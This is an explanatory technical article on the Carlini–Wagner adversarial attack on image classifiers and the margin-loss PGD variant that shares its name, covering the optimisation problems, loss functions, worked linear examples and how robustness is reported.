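# The Carlini–Wagner attacks and their PGD approximations

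## Adversarial examples and the two attacks that share a name

The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW or C&W) measures how small a change to an image will make a neural network misclassify it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and people who propose defences against such changes still report how their networks perform against it. But they use the name for two different algorithms. The first, from the 2016 paper, searches for the nearest image that the network misclassifies. The second is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), a 2017 attack that searches only within a fixed distance of the original image. This version replaces PGD's usual loss function with one of Carlini and Wagner's.

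Two papers can both report "accuracy under CW" but have run different attacks. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) observed that most papers use only the loss from the original attack, and they got completely different results when they ran both versions on the same network. The name is still ambiguous in recent papers. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) presents the CW attack as a change of loss and reports accuracy within a fixed distance, while *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs the original search and reports an average distance. Clearer labels are *original Carlini–Wagner attack* for the 2016 algorithm and *margin-loss PGD* for PGD with the borrowed loss.

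### What counts as an adversarial example

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$ and image $x$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. For three classes with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

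Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is on an image. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. In the example, cross-entropy is about 0.17 if the true class is the one with logit 4, and about 3.17 if it is the one with logit 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower cross-entropy, while an attacker can leave the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise it. The margin loss, the widely reused part of the 2016 paper, is computed from the gap between one class's logit and the largest logit among the others, without using probabilities.

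An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines $x'$ as adversarial for the original $x$ if the network misclassifies $x'$ and $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance measure and $\epsilon$ is a small number called the budget. The definition assumes that a change this small leaves the true class the same, so any change in the network's answer is an error.

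An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner wrote their attack for the targeted case and noted that it can also be used for the untargeted case by running it once for every wrong class and keeping the image closest to the original.

Both algorithms are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the system. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), this includes the training data, architecture and hyperparameters, and the purpose of assuming so much knowledge is to test the system against the worst case. In practice, the most important knowledge for these attacks is the network's weights. An attacker can use them to compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how the loss would respond to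 a tiny change in each pixel value.

Distance needs care, because the two attacks often use different kinds. For a change $\delta$ to the image, the two common measures are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common budget in this literature, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both measures. The first change is much smaller than the second by L-infinity but larger by L2, so a budget in one measure has no straightforward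 equivalent in the other. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that neither measure tracks human perception perfectly.

Whichever distance is used, every pixel value in the altered image must stay in its valid range, $0 \leq x_i + \delta_i \leq 1$. Optimisation researchers call this a box constraint. It applies separately from the budget, so a pixel that is already at 1 cannot get brighter, even if $\epsilon$ would allow it.

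### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Most defence papers report robust accuracy. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, define it as the fraction of test points that the network still classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation of size $\epsilon$ or less. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, because it would require determining, for every test image, whether any perturbation within that limit causes a misclassification.

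An attack tries only some of those changes. If it finds an adversarial example, the network has failed on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the attack may have missed them. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower this bound.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that set out PGD, shows how testing with a weak attack can overestimate a network's robustness. Its CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With an L-infinity budget of 8 (on a 0–255 pixel scale), accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overestimated the network's robustness by at least ten points. The gap can be wider.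 For one network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and colleagues found a gap of more than 22% between the bound from a heavy run of PGD and the bound from their own attack.

Getting a bound from the other side requires proving that no adversarial example exists within the budget. That is much harder, and it is mostly possible only for networks designed to allow such proofs. Most evaluations therefore depend on attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

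Their paper also documents gradient masking, the most common way for an evaluation to go wrong. A network masks its gradients when they are useless for building adversarial examples even though such examples exist. A defence might cause this by including a step that has no derivative, randomising its input, or passing the image through so much computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attack that follows gradients then fails, and the defence looks robust. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. They adapted attacks to each of the seven and defeated six completely and one partially.

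A defense may be masking gradients if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or if an attack with no distance limit still fails on some images, since an attacker who may change everything should always succeed. Carlini and colleagues add, as a further check, that gradient-free attacks should almost never succeed where gradient-based attacks fail.

One defence in the ICLR sample that did not appear to mask gradients was adversarial training, in which adversarial examples are generated during training and the network is taught their correct labels. It is still the dominant approach, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). However, it can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, compared with the 87.3% above after adversarial training.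 The resulting robustness also depends on the attack used to generate the examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step examples with a large budget, the networks learned to handle those examples but showed no robustness to PGD.

### From L-BFGS to PGD

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. NIST traces the idea to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. The term itself comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who found that imperceptible changes could make image networks give almost any answer. They wanted the smallest change $r$ that would turn image $x$ into target class $l$. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum:

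$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The sum balances the size of the change against how far the network is from classifying the image as $l$. They minimised it with a variant of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, that handles box constraints, and repeated the minimisation for different values of $c$ to find an adversarial image close to the original. The method was slow but worked on every network they studied.

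Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, went for speed. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss $J$ for the true label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The method assumes that networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny input changes that all push the output in the same direction add up to a large effect, while the L-infinity distance stays at $\epsilon$. Because the method needs little computation, it also made adversarial training practical. On MNIST, this training cut one type of network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and such tests later turned out to be weak evidence of robustness.

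Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the sign method repeatedly in small steps, clipping the pixel values after each step to keep the image within $\epsilon$ of the original. On ImageNet photographs, this fooled the network more often than a single large step did at small and moderate values of $\epsilon$, and with finer changes.

Carlini and Wagner returned to the 2013 formulation, which minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss. They attached $c$ to the loss term, replaced cross-entropy with a different loss, and used ordinary gradient-based optimisation instead of L-BFGS. They produced versions for L2, L-infinity and L0 distance, where L0 is the number of pixels changed. Their immediate aim was to break defensive distillation, a defence that had mostly resisted earlier attacks, and all three versions succeeded on every image.

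PGD in its now-standard form arrived the following year and belongs to the other line, the one that runs through the sign methods. Carlini and colleagues describe it as nearly identical to Kurakin's iterative method, apart from starting at a random point within the budget. What Mądry and colleagues added was mostly a way of thinking about it. They wrote robust training as a single problem with an attack inside it:

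$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss $L$ that an attacker can cause in a network with weights $\theta$ using changes from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. PGD approximates this maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that when PGD was restarted from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The paper conjectures from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence supports the conjecture for the networks tested, but it doesn't extend to networks that mask their gradients.

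### The missing name

Carlini and Wagner never named their attack. The 2016 paper describes it under the heading "Our Three Attacks", and in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022) Carlini wrote that the source file has a note to self beside that heading that says "better title". At Berkeley they called it the "optimization attack". Carlini didn't name it because it was only gradient descent, which he didn't think deserved a new name, and he now considers that a mistake. He also thinks PGD deserved to win on technical grounds because it is simpler, though having a name may have helped. The phrase "projected gradient descent" does appear in the 2016 paper, as the label for one way of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.

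Other people named the attacks after Carlini and Wagner. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still says they "have come to be known as" Carlini & Wagner attacks. The name is ambiguous because the original paper contained both an algorithm and a loss function. Mądry and colleagues took the loss, optimised it with PGD, and labelled the result "CW" in their tables. They explained this in a sentence, but a label is easier to repeat than its explanation.

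Common practice probably added to the confusion. Athalye and colleagues used PGD for L-infinity distance and the original Carlini–Wagner attack for L2, and a year later Carlini and colleagues recommended starting with the same attacks for each distance. A researcher with an L-infinity defence and working PGD code could add a "CW" column to the results by changing one line of code, whereas the original attack required a separate, slower program. The table compares standard PGD with the two attacks that share the name, with the original in its L2 form.

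| Part | Standard PGD | Margin-loss PGD | Original Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Find any misclassified image within ε | Find any misclassified image within ε | Find the nearest misclassified image |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Squared distance plus c times the margin loss |
| Pixel limits | Projection after each step | Projection after each step | Each pixel written as a tanh function of a free variable |
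| Tuning | Step size, number of steps | Step size, number of steps | Search over c, plus optimiser settings |
| Start | Usually a random point within ε | Usually a random point within ε | Any valid image, inside or outside ε |

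## Nearest adversarial example or fixed budget: the two optimisation problems

For each image, the original Carlini–Wagner attack returns a distance, whereas PGD reports only success or failure, because the two solve different problems. Carlini and Wagner begin with this one, where $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance measure, $C(x)$ is the class that the network assigns to image $x$, and $t$ is the target class:

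$$\min_\delta\; \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta) = t,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The untargeted version replaces $C(x+\delta) = t$ with $C(x+\delta) \neq y$, where $y$ is the true class. PGD works on the inner maximum of the adversarial-training problem, here with the allowed changes written out:

$$\max_\delta\; L(x+\delta, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon,\;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

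*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) derives both optimisation problems from a single problem with two conflicting goals, causing a confident misclassification and keeping the change to the input small. Making misclassification a constraint gives a minimum-distance attack, while constraining the size of the change gives a fixed-budget attack.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that solving the minimum-distance problem is equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every $\epsilon$, which makes it more general but also harder. If the nearest adversarial example lies at distance 0.5, then one exists within every budget of 0.5 or more and within none below that. A success at $\epsilon = 0.6$ shows only that the nearest one is no further away than 0.6. A fixed-budget evaluation needs only a misclassified image within $\epsilon$,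 and maximising a loss is a way of finding one, so the loss doesn't have to reach its highest value.

Gradient methods can't handle the constraint $C(x+\delta) = t$ directly, because the network's answer jumps from one class to another. Carlini and Wagner therefore choose a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the network answers $t$, and add it to the objective with a weight $c > 0$:

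$$\min_\delta\; \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Their $f$ is the margin loss, the subject of the next section. Chan's (2020) lecture slides, *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, describe this formulation as a soft version of the minimum-distance attack. The hard constraint imposes an infinite penalty for missing the target class, whereas the penalty here is only $c$ times the remaining gap. However, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a penalty method may return an image that doesn't satisfy the original constraint. If $c$ is too small, the minimiser is an image that the network still classifies correctly, so the original attack has to try several values of $c$.

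### The three algorithms in outline

The original attack, in its L2 form, runs as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a first value of $c$.
2. Write each pixel as a tanh function of a free variable.
3. Take gradient steps on the free variables to lower $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$.
4. If the network now assigns the target class, keep the image, unless an earlier round found a nearer one.
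5. Lower $c$ after a success, raise it after a failure, and go back to step 3.
6. When the search over $c$ ends, return the nearest image and its distance.

PGD, in the L-infinity form that Mądry and colleagues used, is shorter:

1. Fix $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps, and start at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels.
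3. Raise each pixel value by $\alpha$ where the gradient is positive, and lower it by $\alpha$ where the gradient is negative.
4. Move any value that is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside its valid range, back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then report whether the network misclassifies the result.

Margin-loss PGD changes step 2:

1. Fix $\epsilon$, $\alpha$ and the number of steps, and start at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the image.
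2. Compute the gradient of the margin loss (largest wrong logit minus true logit) with respect to the pixels.
3. Raise or lower each pixel value by $\alpha$, following the sign of the gradient.
4. Move any value that has strayed back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then report whether the network misclassifies the result.

Both versions of PGD use distance only at step 4, and they allow any change within $\epsilon$ without penalty. They therefore don't favour nearer adversarial examples over farther ones within that limit, and the examples they find tend to use most of the budget. The average distance of these examples would mostly reflect the $\epsilon$ that the researcher chose.

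The choice of loss can still affect the strength of the attack. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that, after 1,000 steps from a single start, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 52.45% accuracy under cross-entropy and 50.64% under the margin loss. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, however, the margin loss was weaker, with 40 steps from a single start leaving 94.0% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy. Both comparisons use fixed-budget attacks, so neither gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

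### A linear classifier worked by hand

With two classes and linear logits, both problems have exact solutions, and Chan derives the general formulas. Let $g(x)$ be the logit of the true class minus that of the other class. The network classifies $x$ correctly when $g(x) > 0$. Because the logits are linear, $g$ has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, so $g(x + \delta) = g(x) + w \cdot \delta$ for any change $\delta$ to the input.

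Suppose that the gap at the image is $m = 2$, that the gradient has L2 norm $\|w\|_2 = 4$, and that no pixel is close enough to its limits to get in the way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$g(x+\delta) \;\geq\; 2 - 4\,\|\delta\|_2$$

with equality when $\delta$ points directly against $w$. The gap can therefore reach zero only if the change has length at least $2/4 = 0.5$. That is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, ignoring the hair's breadth needed to break the tie.

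A fixed-budget attack with $\epsilon = 0.4$ can lower the gap to $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$ at best, so the network still classifies the image correctly and the attack fails. With $\epsilon = 0.6$ the gap falls to $-0.4$ and the attack succeeds. The first evaluation would count this image as robust and the second would not, although both attacks lower the gap as far as their budgets allow. The choice of loss makes no difference here because, with two classes, cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, which rises whenever $g$ falls. Standard PGD and margin-loss PGD therefore move in the same direction at every step.

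For the original attack, let $s$ be the distance travelled against $w$. The penalised objective becomes

$$s^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 4s,\; 0)$$

Before the boundary, increasing $s$ raises the distance term at a rate of $2s$ and lowers the loss term at a rate of $4c$. The two rates balance at $s = 2c$. With $c = 0.1$, the best solution is $s = 0.2$, where the gap is still 1.2 and the attack fails. At $c = 0.25$, the minimum reaches $s = 0.5$, and it stays there for every larger $c$ because the loss is zero past the boundary. The search over $c$ therefore ends with a reported distance of 0.5.

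Real networks aren't linear, but the gap divided by the gradient norm is still a useful estimate of the distance to the boundary. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which adjusts its budget as it runs. Until the attack finds an adversarial example, it uses this quotient to estimate the remaining distance. For L-infinity distance, the denominator is the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its absolute values).

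### From distances to robust accuracy and back

A minimum-distance attack on a test set of $N$ images produces a list of distances $d(x_i)$. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose distance exceeds it, a formula that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use in *Adversarial Frontiers*:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[d(x_i) > \epsilon\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack has distance 0, and Pintor and colleagues assign infinity when the attack finds no adversarial example. Increasing $\epsilon$ from zero gives a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy and falls. For the single image in the linear example, the curve is a step from 100% to zero at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

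An attack never finds a distance smaller than the true minimum, so this curve lies on or above the true curve, just as accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) explains that a minimum-distance attack needs only one run to plot the curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each point. For the original Carlini–Wagner attack, that one run includes the whole search over $c$.

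A researcher can also use a fixed-budget attack to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, by searching over $\epsilon$. Cinà and colleagues double the budget after each failure and halve it after each success until they have one of each, then repeatedly test the midpoint. Starting from 0.3 in the linear example, PGD fails at 0.3, succeeds at 0.6, fails at 0.45, succeeds at 0.525 and fails at 0.4875. These five runs narrow the minimum budget to between 0.4875 and 0.525. The procedure assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will also succeed at any larger one. This is true of an exact solver, because the larger set of allowed perturbations contains the smaller, but PGD can fail at a large budget even when it succeeded at a smaller one.

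The conversion works well in practice. Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close its curve came to the best curve obtainable by combining all the attacks tested, with 100% meaning a perfect match. For L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10, the two highest-scoring attacks, at 97.6% and 97.5%, were versions of APGD (a form of PGD that sets its own step size) with a search over $\epsilon$ added. The best attack designed for minimum distance scored 90.8%. Carlini and Wagner had already used such a search to compare their L-infinity attack with Kurakin's iterative method. Their attack usually found nearer examples, but the iterative method did better for the easiest target classes on CIFAR-10, with a mean distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092.

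Minimum-distance attacks can also compete with fixed-budget attacks at a set budget, so the choice of optimisation problem doesn't by itself determine an attack's strength. Pintor and colleagues gave PGD and their own minimum-distance attack 1,000 queries each on an ImageNet network and counted successes within an L2 budget of 0.15. PGD succeeded on 61.7% of images and their attack on 65.8%.

Published results are harder to convert than raw distances, because papers that run the original attack often give only a mean. Here are two invented networks with five test images each:

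| Network | Distances found | Mean | Median | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 100% | 0% |

Network A has the larger mean distance because of one very robust image, but its robust accuracy is much lower than the other network's at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and higher at $\epsilon = 1$. The mean distance is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against $\epsilon$, while robust accuracy at a given budget is the height of that curve at one point, and curves with the same area can have very different heights. The median distance is easier to interpret because it is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to about 50%, but it gives only one point on the curve, usually not the one that another paper reports.

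Leaving out failed attacks can distort the mean further. Carlini and Wagner state that they average over successful attacks only. When they compared losses on MNIST, using the hardest target class for each image, a loss computed from probabilities had a mean distance of 2.93 and the corresponding loss computed from logits had a mean of 6.03. These means are not comparable, because the probability loss succeeded on only 18% of images and the logit loss succeeded on all of them. The mean also depends on the target class. Their L2 attack on an undefended MNIST network had a mean distance of 1.36 for the easiest wrong class, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. Only the figure for the easiest class corresponds to the usual untargeted robust accuracy.

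Crossing curves are common among real defences as well. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that tests one $\epsilon$ at a time. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. Their sample mixes networks trained against different kinds of distance, so the rankings probably changed more than they would among similar defences. Liang and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy at a preset $\epsilon$ is often a bad measure and that the distance for each image is more informative. That seems right for comparing networks in general, but a single $\epsilon$ is still the natural test of a defence claimed to be robust up to exactly that budget.

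### Are the constrained and penalised problems equivalent?

Reported distances give the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if solving the penalised problem leads to that example. Carlini and Wagner state without proof that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent, in the sense that they share an optimal solution for some $c > 0$. In the linear example, they share one for every $c \ge 0.25$. Whether such a $c$ exists in general depends on $f$.

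Take an $f$ that is positive while the attack is failing and exactly zero once it succeeds. Let $\mathcal{D}^*$ be the distance to the nearest adversarial example. At that example the penalised objective equals $\mathcal{D}^*$, because the loss is zero. Changes that go further can't beat it. Smaller changes might, since they save distance but still pay a penalty. None of them wins if

$$c \;\geq\; \frac{\mathcal{D}^* - \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta)}{f(x+\delta)} \quad\text{for every closer } \delta$$

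So a suitable $c$ exists if this ratio is bounded above. It is for the networks in the 2016 paper, which mostly use ReLU units and therefore have logits with finitely many linear pieces. The margin loss grows in proportion to the distance from the adversarial region on pieces that touch it, and stays above some positive value on every other piece, so the denominator can't shrink much faster than the numerator.

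The claim can fail for other losses. Squaring the margin loss makes it fail even for the linear classifier, where the best distance becomes $8c/(1+16c)$, which approaches 0.5 as $c$ grows without reaching it. The squared loss flattens out near the boundary, so covering the last bit of distance would increase the distance term by more than it reduces the weighted loss.

Non-convexity causes a different problem for losses that keep falling below zero after the attack has succeeded, as some of the candidates in the 2016 paper do. Suppose that such a loss is 2 at the original image, 0 at distance 0.5, and $-10$ at distance 0.6, where the network is very confident in the wrong class. With squared distance, the penalised objective at these points is $2c$, $0.25$ and $0.36 - 10c$. The objective at 0.5 is no higher than at the original image only if $c$ is at least 0.125, and no higher than at 0.6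 only if $c$ is at most 0.011. No value of $c$ meets both conditions, so the penalised problem can never select the nearest adversarial example. Cutting the loss off at zero changes the last value to 0.36, and the point at 0.5 then has the lowest objective of the three for any $c$ above 0.125.

Carlini and Wagner's final loss has this cut-off when its confidence setting $\kappa$ is zero, as it was in their main experiments. Their claim is therefore correct for exact solutions on ReLU networks, even though the objective is non-convex. But gradient descent may not find an exact solution. It can settle in a local minimum, which depends on the starting point and on $c$.

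Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on MNIST with values of $c$ between 0.01 and 100. It rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. It always succeeded when $c$ was above 1, but the adversarial examples were further from the original images. Exact minimisation wouldn't produce this increase in distance, because the loss is cut off at zero and any exact solution that reaches the target class is therefore the nearest one. Carlini and Wagner attribute the increase to greedy first steps. When $c$ is large, these steps go in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, regardless of distance. Rony and colleagues note that the best $c$ varies by orders of magnitude between images and between networks, so no single value is safe for all of them.

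PGD also has to solve a non-convex problem, but it fails differently. Suppose one adversarial example lies at distance 0.5 and another at 0.9. The original attack may find only the farther one and return a distance that is too large. PGD with a budget of 0.6 can't return the farther one, because the projection keeps it within the budget, but it can still fail to find the nearer one. Either error makes the network look more robust than it is at $\epsilon = 0.6$. More steps sometimes help. Liang and colleagues tracked two attacks from AutoAttack, APGD (fixed budget) and FAB (minimum distance), on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images. The number of steps needed to reach the best solution varied between images, and both attacks often stopped too early at AutoAttack's default settings.

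## The margin loss and why it replaced cross-entropy

*CARD* (2026), a paper on training small robust networks to imitate larger ones, is typical of fixed-budget evaluations that keep only the loss from the 2016 algorithm. It tests its networks with PGD-20 and CW-20, uses the same step size for both, and describes CW-20 as "a 20-step attack based on the CW margin loss". But Carlini and Wagner chose this loss for finding the nearest adversarial example. Their main argument for it depends on the constant $c$, which PGD doesn't have, so using it in PGD needs a different justification.

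### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner proposed seven candidates for $f$, the original attack's loss for a target class $t$, and tested them on 1,000 random MNIST images. For each loss, they ran 20 steps of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 iterations of Adam (a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes) for each value of $c$. They repeated the test with three ways of keeping pixels valid, and the choice among these made less difference than the choice of loss. The losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

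In the table, $Z_i$ and $F_i$ are the logit and the probability of class $i$ for the altered image $x'$, and $(a)^+$ means $\max(a, 0)$. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of $(a)^+$. The last three columns give the mean L2 distance over successful attacks and the success rate, both measured with the tanh substitution.

| Loss | Formula as printed | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
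|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | $-\text{loss}_{F,t}(x') + 1$ (cross-entropy) | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| $f_2$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| $f_3$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t) - \log 2$ | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| $f_5$ | $-\log(2F_t - 2)$ | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
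| $f_6$ | $(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| $f_7$ | $\text{softplus}(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

The margin loss, $f_6$, had the lowest mean distance in every column among the losses that always succeeded. It is zero once the target class has the largest logit. The losses $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$, which use probabilities directly, failed on roughly half the images with a random target and on more than three quarters with the hardest target, so their low means in the last column cover only the few images on which they succeeded.

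Carlini and Wagner name cross-entropy as the worst-performing loss and note that earlier papers suggested it most often. In their table, however, cross-entropy ($f_1$) never failed, and its mean distances were only about a quarter larger than those of $f_6$.

However, it isn't clear what $f_1$ was. Carlini wrote in 2022 that two of the paper's equations are wrong in ways that a constant rescaling would fix, but he didn't say which two. The most likely are $f_1$ and $f_5$. As printed, $f_1$ falls when the target becomes less probable, so minimising it would push the network away from the target, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The natural repair for $f_5$ is $-\log(2F_t)$, which is zero when the target has a probability of one half and equals the target's cross-entropy minus a constant. If Carlini and Wagner ran this version, one form of cross-entropy came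 within 7% of the margin loss in every column.

### Why a gap in logits suited the original attack

Carlini and Wagner explain the results by how each loss changes between the original image and the adversarial one. For the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, they tracked the target class's logit along the straight line between them. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat near the original image and steep near the boundary.

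A loss that starts out flat is a problem for an attack that uses a single constant $c$ to weight the loss against distance. Suppose there are two classes, the target's logit is 14 behind at the original image, and each unit of distance closes the gap by 10. The boundary is then at distance 1.4. The squared distance grows at a rate of $2s$ after $s$ units, which reaches 2.8 at the boundary. The margin loss falls at a constant rate of 10, so the attack reaches the boundary with any $c$ of 0.28 or more.

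The loss $f_4$ falls at a rate of $10\,F_t(1-F_t)$, which is almost zero at the start because the target's probability is about 0.0000008. The distance term would stop the attack close to the original image unless $c$ is at least about 8,850. But with that $c$, when the attack reaches the boundary, the weighted loss falls at a rate of about 22,000 while the distance term rises at only 2.8. On a real network, where many directions lead to the target, distance would then have almost no influence on which one the attack takes.

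Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of $f_1$ was about $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. They also found that $f_4$ required an average $c$ of $10^6$.

This argument works against raw probabilities, but not against every form of cross-entropy. In the example, the target's cross-entropy, $-\log F_t$, falls at a rate of $10(1-F_t)$, which only drops from 10 to 5 on the way to the boundary. One value of $c$ can work over that whole range, which would explain why $f_5$ did so well. PGD instead maximises the true class's cross-entropy, $-\log F_y$, which does have a tiny gradient while the network is confident. But PGD has no $c$ to set, and for L-infinity distance it uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero.

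### The confidence setting κ

The final version of the loss replaces the cut-off at zero with an adjustable one:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The setting $\kappa$, called the confidence, is the lead in logits that the target must reach before the loss stops falling. With $\kappa = 5$, the attack keeps pushing until the target's logit is 5 above every other. Carlini and Wagner's code writes the same loss as $\max(G + \kappa, 0)$, where $G$ is the gap inside the outer maximum above. The two forms differ only by a constant:

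$$\max(G + \kappa,\, 0) = \max(G,\, -\kappa) + \kappa$$

They have the same gradient everywhere, so gradient descent takes the same steps with either.

A larger $\kappa$ gives adversarial examples that are further from the original but more likely to transfer, which means they also fool a network other than the one attacked. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that fooled the other network rose steadily from $\kappa = 0$ to $\kappa = 20$, where it was close to 100%.

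For untargeted PGD, the attack minimises the corresponding loss, $\max(Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i,\, -\kappa)$. Once the loss reaches its floor of $-\kappa$, its gradient and the sign of that gradient are zero, so later steps don't change the image. With $\kappa = 0$, this happens as soon as the network misclassifies the image. If it misclassifies the random starting point, PGD stays there.

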